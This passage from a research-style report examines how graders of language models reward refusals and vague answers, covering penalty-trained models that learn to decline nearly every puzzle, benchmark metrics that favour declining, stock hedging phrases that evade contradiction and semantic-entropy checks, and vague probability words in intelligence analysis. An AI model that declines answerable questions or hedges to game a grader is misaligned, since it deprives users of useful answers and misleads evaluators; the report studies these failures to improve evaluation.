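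The decision rule does not justify that last result. Mohamadi and colleagues also scored each model under penalties other than the one it had trained with. Under a penalty of 20, the model trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.559 points per puzzle, whereas declining everything scores 0. So a model of the same size had learned a much better policy. The likely cause is that most answers are wrong early in training, so declining is the best choice at that point. Once a model declines every time, it produces no right answers for training to reward. The model trained with a penalty of 10 also came close to declining every time. It declined 97 percent of the easy puzzles around step 80 of training, but only 10 percent by step 300.

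This shows how a model can end up giving an uninformative answer to every question even when the grader has an answer key and a better policy would earn more reward. If the grader had checked only consistency and counted declined pairs as consistent, the model would not have earned more reward by answering again.

Milder penalties may also produce some hedging. The model trained with a penalty of 1 declined 19.5 percent of the puzzles and solved 77.5 percent. When Mohamadi and colleagues had it retry the declined puzzles, with up to 64 attempts per puzzle in all, it solved 92.5 percent and declined only 0.5 percent. It got about four fifths of the 19 percent it had first declined and later answered right. The threshold for a penalty of 1 is only 0.5, so the model seems to have declined puzzles it should have tried. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the later answers may have come from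 attempts where the reasoning happened to go well.

The method also worked on competition mathematics with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 percent, while refusals rose from almost none to 34 percent and right answers fell from about 89 to 63 percent. If the declined problems mostly account for this drop in right answers, the model without a penalty would have solved about three quarters of them. Declining them would still be the better policy, because with a penalty of 10, answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 0.91.

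Each of these models is suited to one penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues also tried to train a single model that would adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated, as Kalai and colleagues' proposal would require. Its refusal rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points across the whole range, compared with 34 for the separately trained models.

### Measuring refusals

A refusal can also earn too much credit from graders who do have an answer key. TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021, contains questions that people often get wrong because of a popular misconception. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "I have no comment" to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness. The benchmark therefore scores informativeness separately, and "I have no comment" gets no credit for it.

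More recent work has mostly found that models decline too seldom. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of them unanswerable because of a false premise or a missing detail. Larger models were hardly better at declining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined unanswerable questions 24 percent less often, on average, than the models they came from. They sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline when it isn't.

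Kirichenko and colleagues also checked for excessive refusals by measuring precision, the share of a model's refusals that were appropriate. Precision was generally high, which is reassuring about the models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier. But a model that seldom declines can easily have high precision, and precision also depends on the mix of questions. If 60 of 100 questions are unanswerable, a model that declines all 100 has a precision of 60 percent. The result is therefore weak evidence of what will happen once developers start rewarding refusals.

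Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, took up the argument about guessing and built a benchmark with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. It has 6,000 factual questions from fields such as law, health and software, and the instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining every question gives a score of 0, which would have placed fourth among the 36 models at launch. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. None of the models exploited this, and even the model that declined most often attempted 42 percent of the questions.

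Scores are now much higher. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the old ones, but declining every question no longer ranks anywhere near the top.

The benchmark's hallucination rate is easier to exploit. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, so a model that declines everything has a perfect rate of 0. On the earlier version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in September 2026, at 1 percent. This model has only about a billion parameters, and it must have declined or partly answered almost every question it did not get right.

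Gemini 4 Argon now has the lowest rate, at 4 percent. Its net score is outside the top three, so it got fewer than half of the questions right, while Fable 5.1 got 68 percent. Argon may know less than Fable, or it may be declining questions it could have answered. We can't tell which from these figures. Fable's figures imply that about 22 percent of its answers were wrong, so it gives a wrong answer to roughly two thirds of the questions it doesn't get right.

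Combining accuracy and hallucination rate in one index can favor declining even when a model's answer would certainly be right. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's main index gives accuracy a weight of 10 percent and the complement of the hallucination rate 5 percent. Suppose a model gets 68 questions in 100 right, gets 22 wrong and declines 10. If it then correctly answers one it had declined, its accuracy rises by 1 point, which adds 0.10 points to the index. But the 22 wrong answers are now a share of 31 questions not answered correctly, instead of 32, so the hallucination rate rises from 68.8 to 71.0 percent, which lowers the index by 0.11 points. The model therefore scores slightly lower than if it had declined.

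### Reporting coverage

A simple improvement is to report coverage, the share of questions the model answered, next to every consistency or accuracy rate. The model with 100 pairs would then have 80 percent consistency at full coverage before training and 92.9 percent at 70 percent coverage afterwards. Readers could see that the model answers fewer questions after training, but they still couldn't tell whether it has improved.

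A risk-coverage curve helps distinguish a model that has only learned to decline from one that has improved in other ways. The evaluator gets an answer and a confidence from the model for every question, then sorts the questions from most to least confident. The curve shows the risk at every level of coverage, where the risk at 70 percent coverage is the error rate on the most confident 70 percent of questions. If training has only taught the model to decline, it moves along its old curve. If the model knows more, or judges better which of its answers are doubtful, the curve gets lower.

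The evaluator could score the original model on the 100 pairs after dropping the 30 it was least confident about. If the score is also 92.9 percent, the training taught the model only to say "I don't know" where it was already unsure.

The mathematics results of Mohamadi and colleagues provide three points of this kind, although each comes from a separately trained model.

| Penalty in training | Coverage | Risk |
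|---|---|---|
| 0 | nearly 100% | 11.4% |
| 1 | about 94% | about 6.7% |
| 10 | about 66% | about 4.2% |

Giving up the first 6 points of coverage lowered the models' risk by almost 5 points, while giving up the next 28 lowered it by only 2.5. Whether those 28 were worth giving up depends on how much the grader deducts for an error. The model trained with a penalty of 10 scores higher than the one trained with a penalty of 1 if the grader deducts 10 points per error, and lower if it deducts 1.

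A grader can also combine the whole range of thresholds into one number. In the version of the rule where a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and declining t, a model with confidence p answers when t is below p and declines when t is above it. Its average score over all values of t from 0 to 1 is p + (1 − p²)/2 if its answer is right and (1 − p²)/2 if it is wrong. Artificial Analysis multiplies this average by 100 to get the Decision Score, which it uses for the tests with known answers in its Decision Index. An answer given with 90 percent confidence scores 99.5 if it is right and 9.5 if it is wrong. A model that puts all its probability on "I don't know" scores 50. A model that reports its true confidence p has an expected score of 50(1 + p²), so any knowledge at all gives it a higher expected score than declining.

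These repairs need more than a log of the model's answers. For a full curve, the evaluator needs a best guess and a confidence even for questions the model would normally decline. Someone also has to decide what counts as declining. Kirichenko and colleagues used a language model as the judge, which was right on 88 percent of a human-labeled sample. Vague answers that aren't outright refusals make this judgment harder.

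Measuring risk requires an answer key. Without one, an evaluator can still plot inconsistency against coverage, but a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to every event and its opposite would get the best possible curve, with zero inconsistency at full coverage.

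## How vague free-form answers avoid contradiction

A vague answer counts as an answer, so it doesn't lower coverage as a refusal would, but it is almost as hard to contradict. Graders find fewer conflicts between statements that rule out less.

### How a grader compares two texts

The grader checks whether the answers to a question and its negation can both be true. The usual standard for a question and its paraphrase is stricter, requiring the two answers to mean the same thing. The grader can be a language model that reads both answers, or an entailment classifier, a smaller model that estimates whether one sentence follows from another. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, count two answers as equivalent if the classifier gives a probability above 0.5 for entailment in each direction. "Inflation will be 3.1 percent" and "inflation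 will be above 3 percent" can both be true, but they are not equivalent, because the first entails the second but not vice versa.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position* to train on such judgments in general. A set of answers scores 0 if it is consistent and −1 if it isn't. A language model can do the judging, since spotting an inconsistency is easier than writing consistent answers. They acknowledge that models might converge on "overly conservative behaviors that trivially avoid contradiction", and suggest either also rewarding helpful and specific answers during the same training, or using consistency training as a late refinement that keeps the model close to its earlier behavior. The first option needs a grader that can recognize specificity, while the second can preserve the model's existing specificity but can't add to it.

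### Why weaker claims are harder to contradict

Suppose next year's inflation must fall into one of ten bands, and treat an answer as the set of bands it allows. Two answers contradict each other if they have no band in common. Of the 1,023 possible answers, 2^(10 − k) − 1 contradict an answer that allows k bands, because a contradicting answer can allow only the other bands. The last column of the table shows the chance that two answers that allow the same number of bands contradict each other if a model picks the bands at random.

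| Bands allowed | Answers that contradict it | Chance that two random answers conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 511 | 90% |
| 3 | 127 | 29% |
| 5 | 31 | 0.4% |
| 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The random model has no information about inflation, but its answers almost never contradict each other once each covers five of the ten bands. Contradictions are impossible when each answer covers six or more, because any two answers must then overlap.

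In the early 1950s the philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap proposed measuring the content of a statement by how improbable it is. With logarithms to base 2, the content of a statement A in bits is

content(A) = −log₂ P(A).

The probabilities in the next table are assumptions about what the evidence supports before anyone answers.

| Statement | Probability that it is true | Content |
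|---|---|---|
| "Inflation will be 3.0 to 3.2 percent" | 0.05 | 4.32 bits |
| "Inflation will be above 2 percent" | 0.70 | 0.51 bits |
| "Inflation could rise or fall" | 1 | 0 bits |

A model can avoid contradicting itself by giving answers with little content. If two statements can't both be true, their probabilities add up to at most 1, so they can't both be above 0.5. A statement with a probability above 0.5 has less than 1 bit of content, so a model that keeps every answer below 1 bit won't contradict itself on any pair of questions. High content doesn't make a statement good, though. "Inflation will be 40 percent" has a lot of content and is almost certainly false.

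Avoiding contradiction is harder when answers are checked in larger groups. Any two of the answers "Lee or Park will win", "Park or Cruz will win" and "Lee or Cruz will win" are compatible, but no single winner fits all three. For a model to be guaranteed to pass a check on n answers together, each answer must have a probability above 1 − 1/n. This limits the content to 0.58 bits per answer in groups of three and 0.15 bits in groups of ten. So a stricter check can lead a model that is only avoiding contradiction to give even vaguer answers.

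### One question asked three ways

Here a specific and a vague answerer each get a question, its negation and a paraphrase, in separate sessions.

| | Specific | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Will inflation be above 3 percent next year? | "Yes, about 3.3 percent." | "That depends on energy prices and wages." |
| Will inflation be 3 percent or lower next year? | "Yes, about 2.9 percent." | "That depends on energy prices and wages." |
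| Will prices rise by more than 3 percent next year? | "No, about 2.8 percent." | "That depends on energy prices and wages." |
| *Question and negation* | Contradiction | Both can be true |
| *Question and paraphrase* | Not equivalent | Equivalent |

The vague answerer passes both checks that the specific one fails. Yet the specific answers are all close to 3 percent, so any one of them would give a reader a fair idea of what to expect.

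A vague answerer can pass tests for both contradiction and equivalence by repeating one stock sentence. The four different evasive replies about the Clean Rivers Bill at the start of this report never contradicted one another, but they would probably fail an equivalence test, because "it has momentum" doesn't entail "passage is possible if the committee moves in time".

A claim can lose content simply by leaving out the date. Suppose a central bank has a 30 percent chance of cutting interest rates in any given year. "The bank will cut rates within a year" has 1.74 bits of content. "The bank will cut rates within ten years" has 0.04 bits, because the probability of at least one cut is 97 percent. If the claim has no date, only "the bank will never cut rates" contradicts it.

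Undefined terms avoid contradiction by letting the grader choose a reading. If inflation falls from 3.4 to 2.9 percent over a year, it has eased but is still high compared with a 2 percent target. "Inflation will stay high" and "inflation will ease" can therefore both be true, and a grader told to flag only definite contradictions will let them pass. A stricter grader would catch this pair but would also flag some compatible answers.

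"It depends" can be a useful answer if it is followed by the conditions and the outcome expected under each. "Inflation will be about 4 percent if oil goes above $120, and about 2.5 percent otherwise" is easy to check. But no outcome can contradict "If oil prices jump, inflation could rise", because of the word "could". Even with "will" instead of "could", the claim is false only if oil prices jump and inflation doesn't rise. If oil prices have a 20 percent chance of jumping, and inflation would rise in half of those cases, the claim has a 90 percent chance of being true and an information content of 0.15 bits.

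Lists of considerations are harder to detect by measuring content. "Wage settlements averaged 4.1 percent last quarter, but retail sales fell by 0.6 percent" is precise and detailed, but almost none of it concerns next year's inflation. The relevant measure is how far an answer should move the reader's probability for the outcome in question, which is zero if the considerations on the two sides cancel out.

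### When vagueness looks like confidence

Semantic entropy is a popular measure of how uncertain a model is, and a uniformly vague model can get the best possible score on it. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains, the evaluator samples several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same, and computes

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. With five samples, *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives a range from 0, if all five agree, to 2.32 bits, if all five differ. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting made-up answers, interprets a low value as "suggesting factual grounding".

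Suppose a model answers "What will inflation be next year?" five times, giving 3.1 percent three times, 2.8 percent once and 2.4 percent once. The group shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 1.37 bits. A second model replies "it will depend on energy prices and wages" all five times, so its entropy is 0 and it appears certain.

The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so the content of the answers doesn't affect the score. Pishehvar and colleagues point out that five copies of a wrong answer also score 0. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured the effect on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions. Semantic entropy was higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one only about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Pishehvar and colleagues got 87 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose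 numerical answers leave no room for vagueness.

Vague answers go undetected only if they are all vague in the same way. "It depends on wages" and "it depends on energy prices" don't entail each other, so they would fall into different groups and raise the entropy. The classifier can also split answers that mean the same thing, as *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) warns. A model that hedges differently each time may therefore correctly appear uncertain. But a training reward for low entropy would favor repeating one stock phrase. Pishehvar and colleagues extract a short answer from each reply before grouping, which would help if the extractor marked replies that contain no answer and the grader counted them separately. If all the replies without an answer went into one group, the entropy would still be 0.

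### Requiring a number, a date or a fixed phrase

Requiring a number or a date rules out vague prose, but a model can still hedge with a probability of 0.5, a range from 0 to 10 percent or a deadline in 2100. The requirement helps because it lets the evaluator see how wide the answer is.

A milder requirement is to choose from a fixed list of phrases. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested how nine language models use such lists. They constructed 100 probability distributions, drew 100 values from each to simulate a forecasting system's output, and showed the values to the models. Each model picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. The consistency score measured how often a model chose the same phrase when given the same prompt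 again. The calibration score measured whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers, which is a looser standard than matching stated probabilities to frequencies.

| GPT-5.4's choice of phrase | Consistency | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| How likely the event is | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| How certain the forecast is | 1.00 | 0.37 |

GPT-5.4 would get full marks in both rows on a check of consistency alone. On the second task, all nine models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", regardless of how spread out the values were. Including the exact parameters of the distribution in the prompt did not help, so the models seem to have trouble with choosing the words rather than with the statistics.

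The 0.37 score probably overstates the problem. It includes a penalty for unused phrases, so a model that used three of the seven in perfect order could score at most 0.56. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured uncertainty by the variance of the distribution instead of by a notional sample size, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. All the distributions were also fairly narrow, with standard deviations of no more than about 7 percentage points, so "somewhat certain" may have been a reasonable description of many of them. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues acknowledge that some of the caution may be appropriate. Still, a reader learns little when the same few phrases describe forecasts of very different precision. People also use such words imprecisely, as the next section describes.

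### Scoring what a reader learns

A grader can also test directly whether an answer helps its reader. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) turns this test into a training reward. The model writes a paragraph on a topic. A reader then gets a related question and, using only the paragraph, assigns a probability to each possible answer. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the right answer.

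Suppose a question has ten possible answers, and the model's information supports a 60 percent probability for one of them. In each row of the table, the reader spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other nine.

| What the paragraph conveys | Reader's probability for the favorite | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the answer | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| The favorite is about 60 percent likely | 0.60 | −1.55 |
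| The favorite is almost certain | 0.99 | −2.73 |

The model loses reward for saying nothing useful and for bluffing. A list of considerations also scores badly unless it helps the reader choose among the answers.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, in two stages. They first sampled many paragraphs on each topic, had another model summarize them with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared, and trained Llama on the summaries. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward just described, using a trained model in place of human readers because collecting human forecasts for every paragraph would be too expensive. In the final test, human readers' forecasts were better calibrated and at least as accurate when based on this model's paragraphs rather than those of a version trained only to be correct.

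This is the most direct remedy for vague prose, but it needs correct answers, which Band and colleagues took from a trivia dataset. It also rewards only information relevant to the training questions. A model might learn to exploit the stand-in reader, so Band and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage model.

Vague answers would still pass a test that measured only the reader's calibration. If every paragraph left readers with a confidence equal to the model's average accuracy, they would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell correct claims from incorrect ones. Band and colleagues checked for this problem and found that their model expressed a wide range of confidence levels.

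Eikema and colleagues (2025) later introduced Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. According to Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, it aims to make a model's words only as decisive as the model is certain, and it improved models' use of hedging words. This target doesn't depend on outcomes. But if the trainer estimates the model's uncertainty from how much its sampled answers differ, a model that is always vague will again look certain.

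### Rewarding supported detail

Long answers allow another kind of vagueness, because a grader who counts the share of correct claims gives full credit to vague ones that are true. "He worked in motor racing" counts as much as the name of the team or the year he joined. Band and colleagues saw signs of this when their models wrote biographies of 500 people. A language model split each biography into claims and dropped the subjective ones, and a fact-checker compared the rest with Wikipedia. To their surprise, the model that had only been through the first stage of training was more accurate than the version trained by reinforcement learning to be correct. They attribute this to the first model making more claims that were less "precise" but still correct.

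A grader can reward detail by also setting a target for the number of supported claims. Suppose the target is 20. One biography makes 5 claims, all supported, so its precision is 1 but it reaches only a quarter of the target. Another makes 25 claims, 20 of them supported, so its precision is 0.8 and it reaches the full target. The harmonic mean of the two measures is 0.40 for the first biography and 0.89 for the second, whereas the first would score higher on precision alone.

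A model can reach the target number of claims with trivial ones such as "he was born", "he had a career" and "he worked with colleagues". Weighting each claim by its content would fix this in principle, because trivial claims have a probability near 1 and so a content near 0. But someone would have to estimate the probability of every claim and supply a reference text to check the claims against.

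### Juries with opposed outlooks

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without an answer key, to make what it says about its own behavior match what it does. In one prompt, the model states a rule for how it handles a category of requests, such as those involving discrimination. In another, it responds to an actual request of that kind, and a judge decides whether the response follows the rule. In early attempts, models often reported the principle "be safe" in every situation. This may have been accurate by the model's own idea of safety, but nobody could use it to predict which requests the model would refuse.

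They responded by asking for concrete criteria instead of a general principle and by replacing the single judge with a jury. The eight jurors are the same language model with different instructions. Four each favor one of utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics and care ethics, and the other four each reject one. The score is the jurors' average probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the response follows the rule.

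The jury's purpose is to test how precisely a rule is worded, not to settle an ethical question. "Be safe" could mean refusing almost everything or very little, and a single judge's outlook can decide which reading counts. Jurors with opposed outlooks are more likely to disagree about a vague rule, which lowers the average. They should all reach much the same verdict on a precise rule.

In the best-known result, Pres and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read Llama's stated rules and write new requests that Llama should refuse if the rules were accurate. Llama refused 36 percent of these requests before the researchers trained its explanations and 92 percent afterward. It still complied with 99 percent of the requests that its rules allowed.

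Part of this gain may have come from replacing the rules with ones that were easier to follow. In one example, a user asked for a company policy that gave an AI assistant ultimate control over product priorities. Llama's original rule for requests about AI and human control concerned statements about its inner workings, and all eight jurors found that its response didn't comply. After training, the rule for the same category prohibited instructions for hacking credit card systems, for suicide methods and for physical harm. Llama still wrote the policy, and all eight jurors now found that it complied, although they were supposed to reject any rule that wasn't relevant to the request. The new rule is worded specifically, but it excludes almost nothing that a user in this category would ask for. An auditor who writes requests from such rules will also tend to ask for things that a safety-trained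 model refuses anyway. One test request was for the steps to engineer a deadly virus.

A second test avoids this problem, because Gemini wrote its 400 borderline requests without seeing the rules. It then predicted whether Llama would refuse each one. The published figures imply that its accuracy rose from about 71 percent with the old rules to about 95 percent with the trained ones, while its accuracy without rules stayed at about 73 percent. The trained rules were therefore much more informative, even if part of what they conveyed was that Llama refuses very little. It is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the jury, since the demand for concrete criteria was also in place.

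A jury can still approve of vague rules. When Pres and colleagues trained Llama's responses but not its rules, the jury's scores went up, but Gemini predicted the responses less accurately with the rules than without them. The responses had moved toward generic good behavior, which satisfies a vague rule on most readings.

The jury also had little effect on Qwen3-8B, a model that complied with nearly every request in the training data. Its jurors were almost unanimous from the first step, and a vague rule could score about as well as a specific one because the model refused too rarely to test either. Pres and colleagues recommend adding requests close to the line between refusing and complying, where a vague rule is more likely to divide the jurors.

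## Vague probability words in intelligence analysis and punditry

People give vague answers too, and US intelligence analysts have worried about theirs since the early 1950s. Their experience shows how a phrase such as "serious possibility" can protect its author and leave the reader worse off.

### "A serious possibility"

In a March 1951 estimate, the US intelligence agencies told policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the board that had agreed to this wording. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalled that a senior State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was taken aback, because he and his staff had thought the phrase meant much lower odds.

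Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent. This was the board's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether its members had only seemed to agree on the earlier ones too.

With a range that wide, the board could also have called peace a serious possibility without contradicting itself. It could also update the estimate without changing any odds. *NIE 29/1* (1951), a follow-up, reported that continuing military preparations near Yugoslavia gave "added emphasis" to the earlier conclusion. If the board had used numbers, it would have had to decide whether the chance had risen from, say, 40 to 50 percent or from 65 to 75. No attack came, and nobody could say whether the estimates had been wrong.

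Ten years later a similar phrase may have contributed to a disaster. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30 percent chance of success. In their written advice to President Kennedy, they said it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote this thought people would take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favorable.

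### How a vague word escapes blame

If a phrase can mean anything from 20 to 80 percent, its author can claim to have meant 80 percent if the event happens and 20 percent if it doesn't. The Brier score is 0.04 in both cases. A forecaster who has to give a number in advance can expect a score that good only if the evidence justifies a probability of at least about 96 percent or at most about 4 percent.

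Forecasts that something "could" or "may" happen are even harder to score, especially if they have no date. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 2,315 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. About 16 percent used words such as "could" or "might", which were too imprecise to translate into a number. Of the forecasts with a number, about 20 percent had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst hadn't defined the event precisely enough. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), could code only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts, leaving 44 percent unscored.

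One way to score forecasts written in words is to have readers estimate the probabilities they imply. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) used this method to compare US intelligence reports with a market in which analysts bet on events. But a bad score could mean that the author forecast badly or that the reader misunderstood. A critical commentary, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019), adds that such markets may attract analysts who are better at forecasting and more comfortable with numbers.

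Kent thought that writers often use vague wording without realizing it, because they want a phrase that seems definite but relieves them of responsibility for the judgment. The worst of his examples is "reportedly," because the reports intelligence officers handle every day range from almost certainly true to almost certainly nonsense.

### Blame and applause

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has long argued that organizations encourage vague language through how they assign blame. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, point out that missing a big event usually brings an analyst more blame than a false alarm. If a missed attack brings nine times as much, an analyst who wants to avoid blame should warn of any attack with a probability above 10 percent. After a scandal over a false alarm, the same analyst will warn less often, despite learning nothing new about attacks.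 Tetlock and Mellers call this "don't make the last mistake" response the crudest form of organizational learning. A phrase that covers 20 to 80 percent is safer for the analyst than either policy, because it can later be presented as a warning or as a reassurance.

Pundits risk less than intelligence analysts when they make a wrong forecast, and they gain more from making an exciting one. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked 284 experts for numerical forecasts on politics and economics. They did better than undergraduates, but even the best of them did much worse than statistical models. They also tended to be overconfident, especially those the media consulted most.

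This suggests that audiences reward confidence, which seems to discourage hedging. But a pundit can sound confident and still commit to very little by leaving out the date, as in "this government is finished".

Even when Tetlock's questions called for numerical answers, experts whose forecasts failed would argue that the event had almost happened or was still coming. Tetlock and Mellers concede that such excuses are sometimes right. If a forecaster gave a high probability to a deadly clash between China and Japan by a certain date, and two ships nearly opened fire, the forecast may have been better than its score. A single forecast can't show whether the excuse is right, but over hundreds of forecasts, some near misses should also have helped the forecaster.

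Forecasting tournaments change the incentives by requiring a numerical probability that an event will happen by a set date, and by rewarding accuracy. IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a series of them in 2011, and a team led by Tetlock and Mellers won. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) found that the winning team's forecasters were overconfident by only about 3 percent, and by 1 percent if they had training and worked in groups.

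### What verbal categories cost

Friedman and colleagues, who included Tetlock and Mellers, used the tournament data to estimate how much accuracy forecasters lose when they use words instead of numbers. The data included 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They sorted the forecasts into the probability ranges that various phrases imply, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its range, and recalculated the Brier scores.

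A reader can infer from "we judge" or "we believe" only that something is more likely than not, so these phrases amount to two categories, with midpoints of 25 and 75 percent. Low, moderate and high confidence make three categories. The table shows the average percentage by which the Brier score worsened.

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
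| The seven bands of the 2015 US word scale | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| Three confidence levels | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236.1% |
| Two categories | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters, the top 2 percent of performers each year, lost the most from rounding. Their percentage losses are so large partly because their scores were already close to zero. If someone gives 95 percent to an event that happens, rounding to 75 percent raises the Brier score from 0.0025 to 0.0625, which is 25 times as high but a difference of only 0.06.

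The first row is more favorable to probability words than the study's conclusions suggest. Rounding to the official US scale reduced the average forecaster's accuracy by less than 1 percent. This scale has narrow bands at both ends, where precision matters most to good forecasters. On a scale with seven equal bands, a forecast of 1 percent becomes 7 percent.

But these figures are based on the assumption that readers take every phrase to mean the midpoint of its category. The Yugoslavia estimate failed because people read the same words differently, which rounding doesn't capture, so undefined words probably do more harm than the figures show. Everyone in the tournament also gave numbers, so the study didn't compare people who used words with people who used numbers. The forecasters were volunteers who looked an average of 76 days ahead, so the results may not hold for forecasts about the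 next decade.

### Canadian analysts who knew more than they claimed

Mandel and Barnes studied forecasts from reports that fifteen analysts wrote for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011 as part of their ordinary work. The reports covered the Middle East and Africa. Internal versions had a number beside each forecast, such as "very unlikely [1/10]", but the finished versions left the numbers out. Two outside experts then determined what had happened. Removing the unclear cases left 1,514 forecasts to score.

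The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Their forecasts explained 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 percent for the best forecasters in *Expert Political Judgment*.

The analysts were also underconfident. Events they considered likely happened more often than their forecasts implied, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. When Mandel and Barnes moved the forecasts away from 50 percent, for example by turning 0.75 into 0.9 and 0.25 into 0.1, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The success of this adjustment, which is the reverse of shrinkage, indicates that the analysts had been hedging, since they could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't better than their forecasts implied.

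The underconfidence was worse on questions that mattered more to policymakers and on harder questions, where people are usually more overconfident. Mandel and Barnes think this is because analysts must defend their forecasts to managers and skeptical readers. Tetlock and Mellers think the same pressure helped make the forecasts good.

Mandel and Barnes doubt that the analysts were just playing it safe, because few forecasts were between 40 and 60 percent. This is a reasonable argument, but the 372 forecasts with words such as "could" and "might" had no number, so they couldn't appear in that range. Mandel and Barnes themselves assume that readers would take such words to mean fifty-fifty, so an analyst who wanted to avoid committing could write "might" instead of "5/10". Still, counting all of these forecasts as 0.5 raises the average Brier score only to 0.097, so leaving them out doesn't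 explain the analysts' apparent skill.

However, the questions may have been easy. Tetlock and Mellers note that more than half of the forecasts had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, and that experts rated the questions' difficulty after the fact. In the follow-up study of 3,622 forecasts, those that could be coded again showed good accuracy and underconfidence.

National security officials aren't always this cautious. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found that the officials he surveyed were generally overconfident. This would fit the accountability explanation, since officials don't have to defend survey answers to a manager.

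### The case for words

Defenders of vague probability words usually argue that numbers suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction".

In the tournament, rounding forecasts to seven categories made the forecasters as a group less accurate on 42 percent of the questions, so some of their finer distinctions contained information. Superforecasters could reliably use about 11 categories, but the regressions of Friedman and colleagues imply only three or four for a typical individual. That estimate may be too low, because one person's record is often too short to reveal a small loss of accuracy. Still, it gives Lowenthal's doubt some support where a report depends on one ordinary analyst.

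*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) used survey experiments with national security professionals to test how numerical probabilities affect the people who use them. Those who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. But having to produce numbers themselves made people more overconfident, especially those who were poor at estimating. This is a drawback of asking everyone for numbers, though training might correct it.

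Kent wanted analysts to use "possible" when the evidence didn't support any odds. They were always to use it without an adjective, and only to mean that something was neither certain nor impossible. "Serious possibility", by contrast, hints at high odds without stating them. Kent also complained that policymakers wouldn't let analysts say that a question couldn't be answered. They would ask what the analysts were paid for, or threaten to go to someone who knew less. An analyst under that pressure may write something vague instead of "we can't tell".

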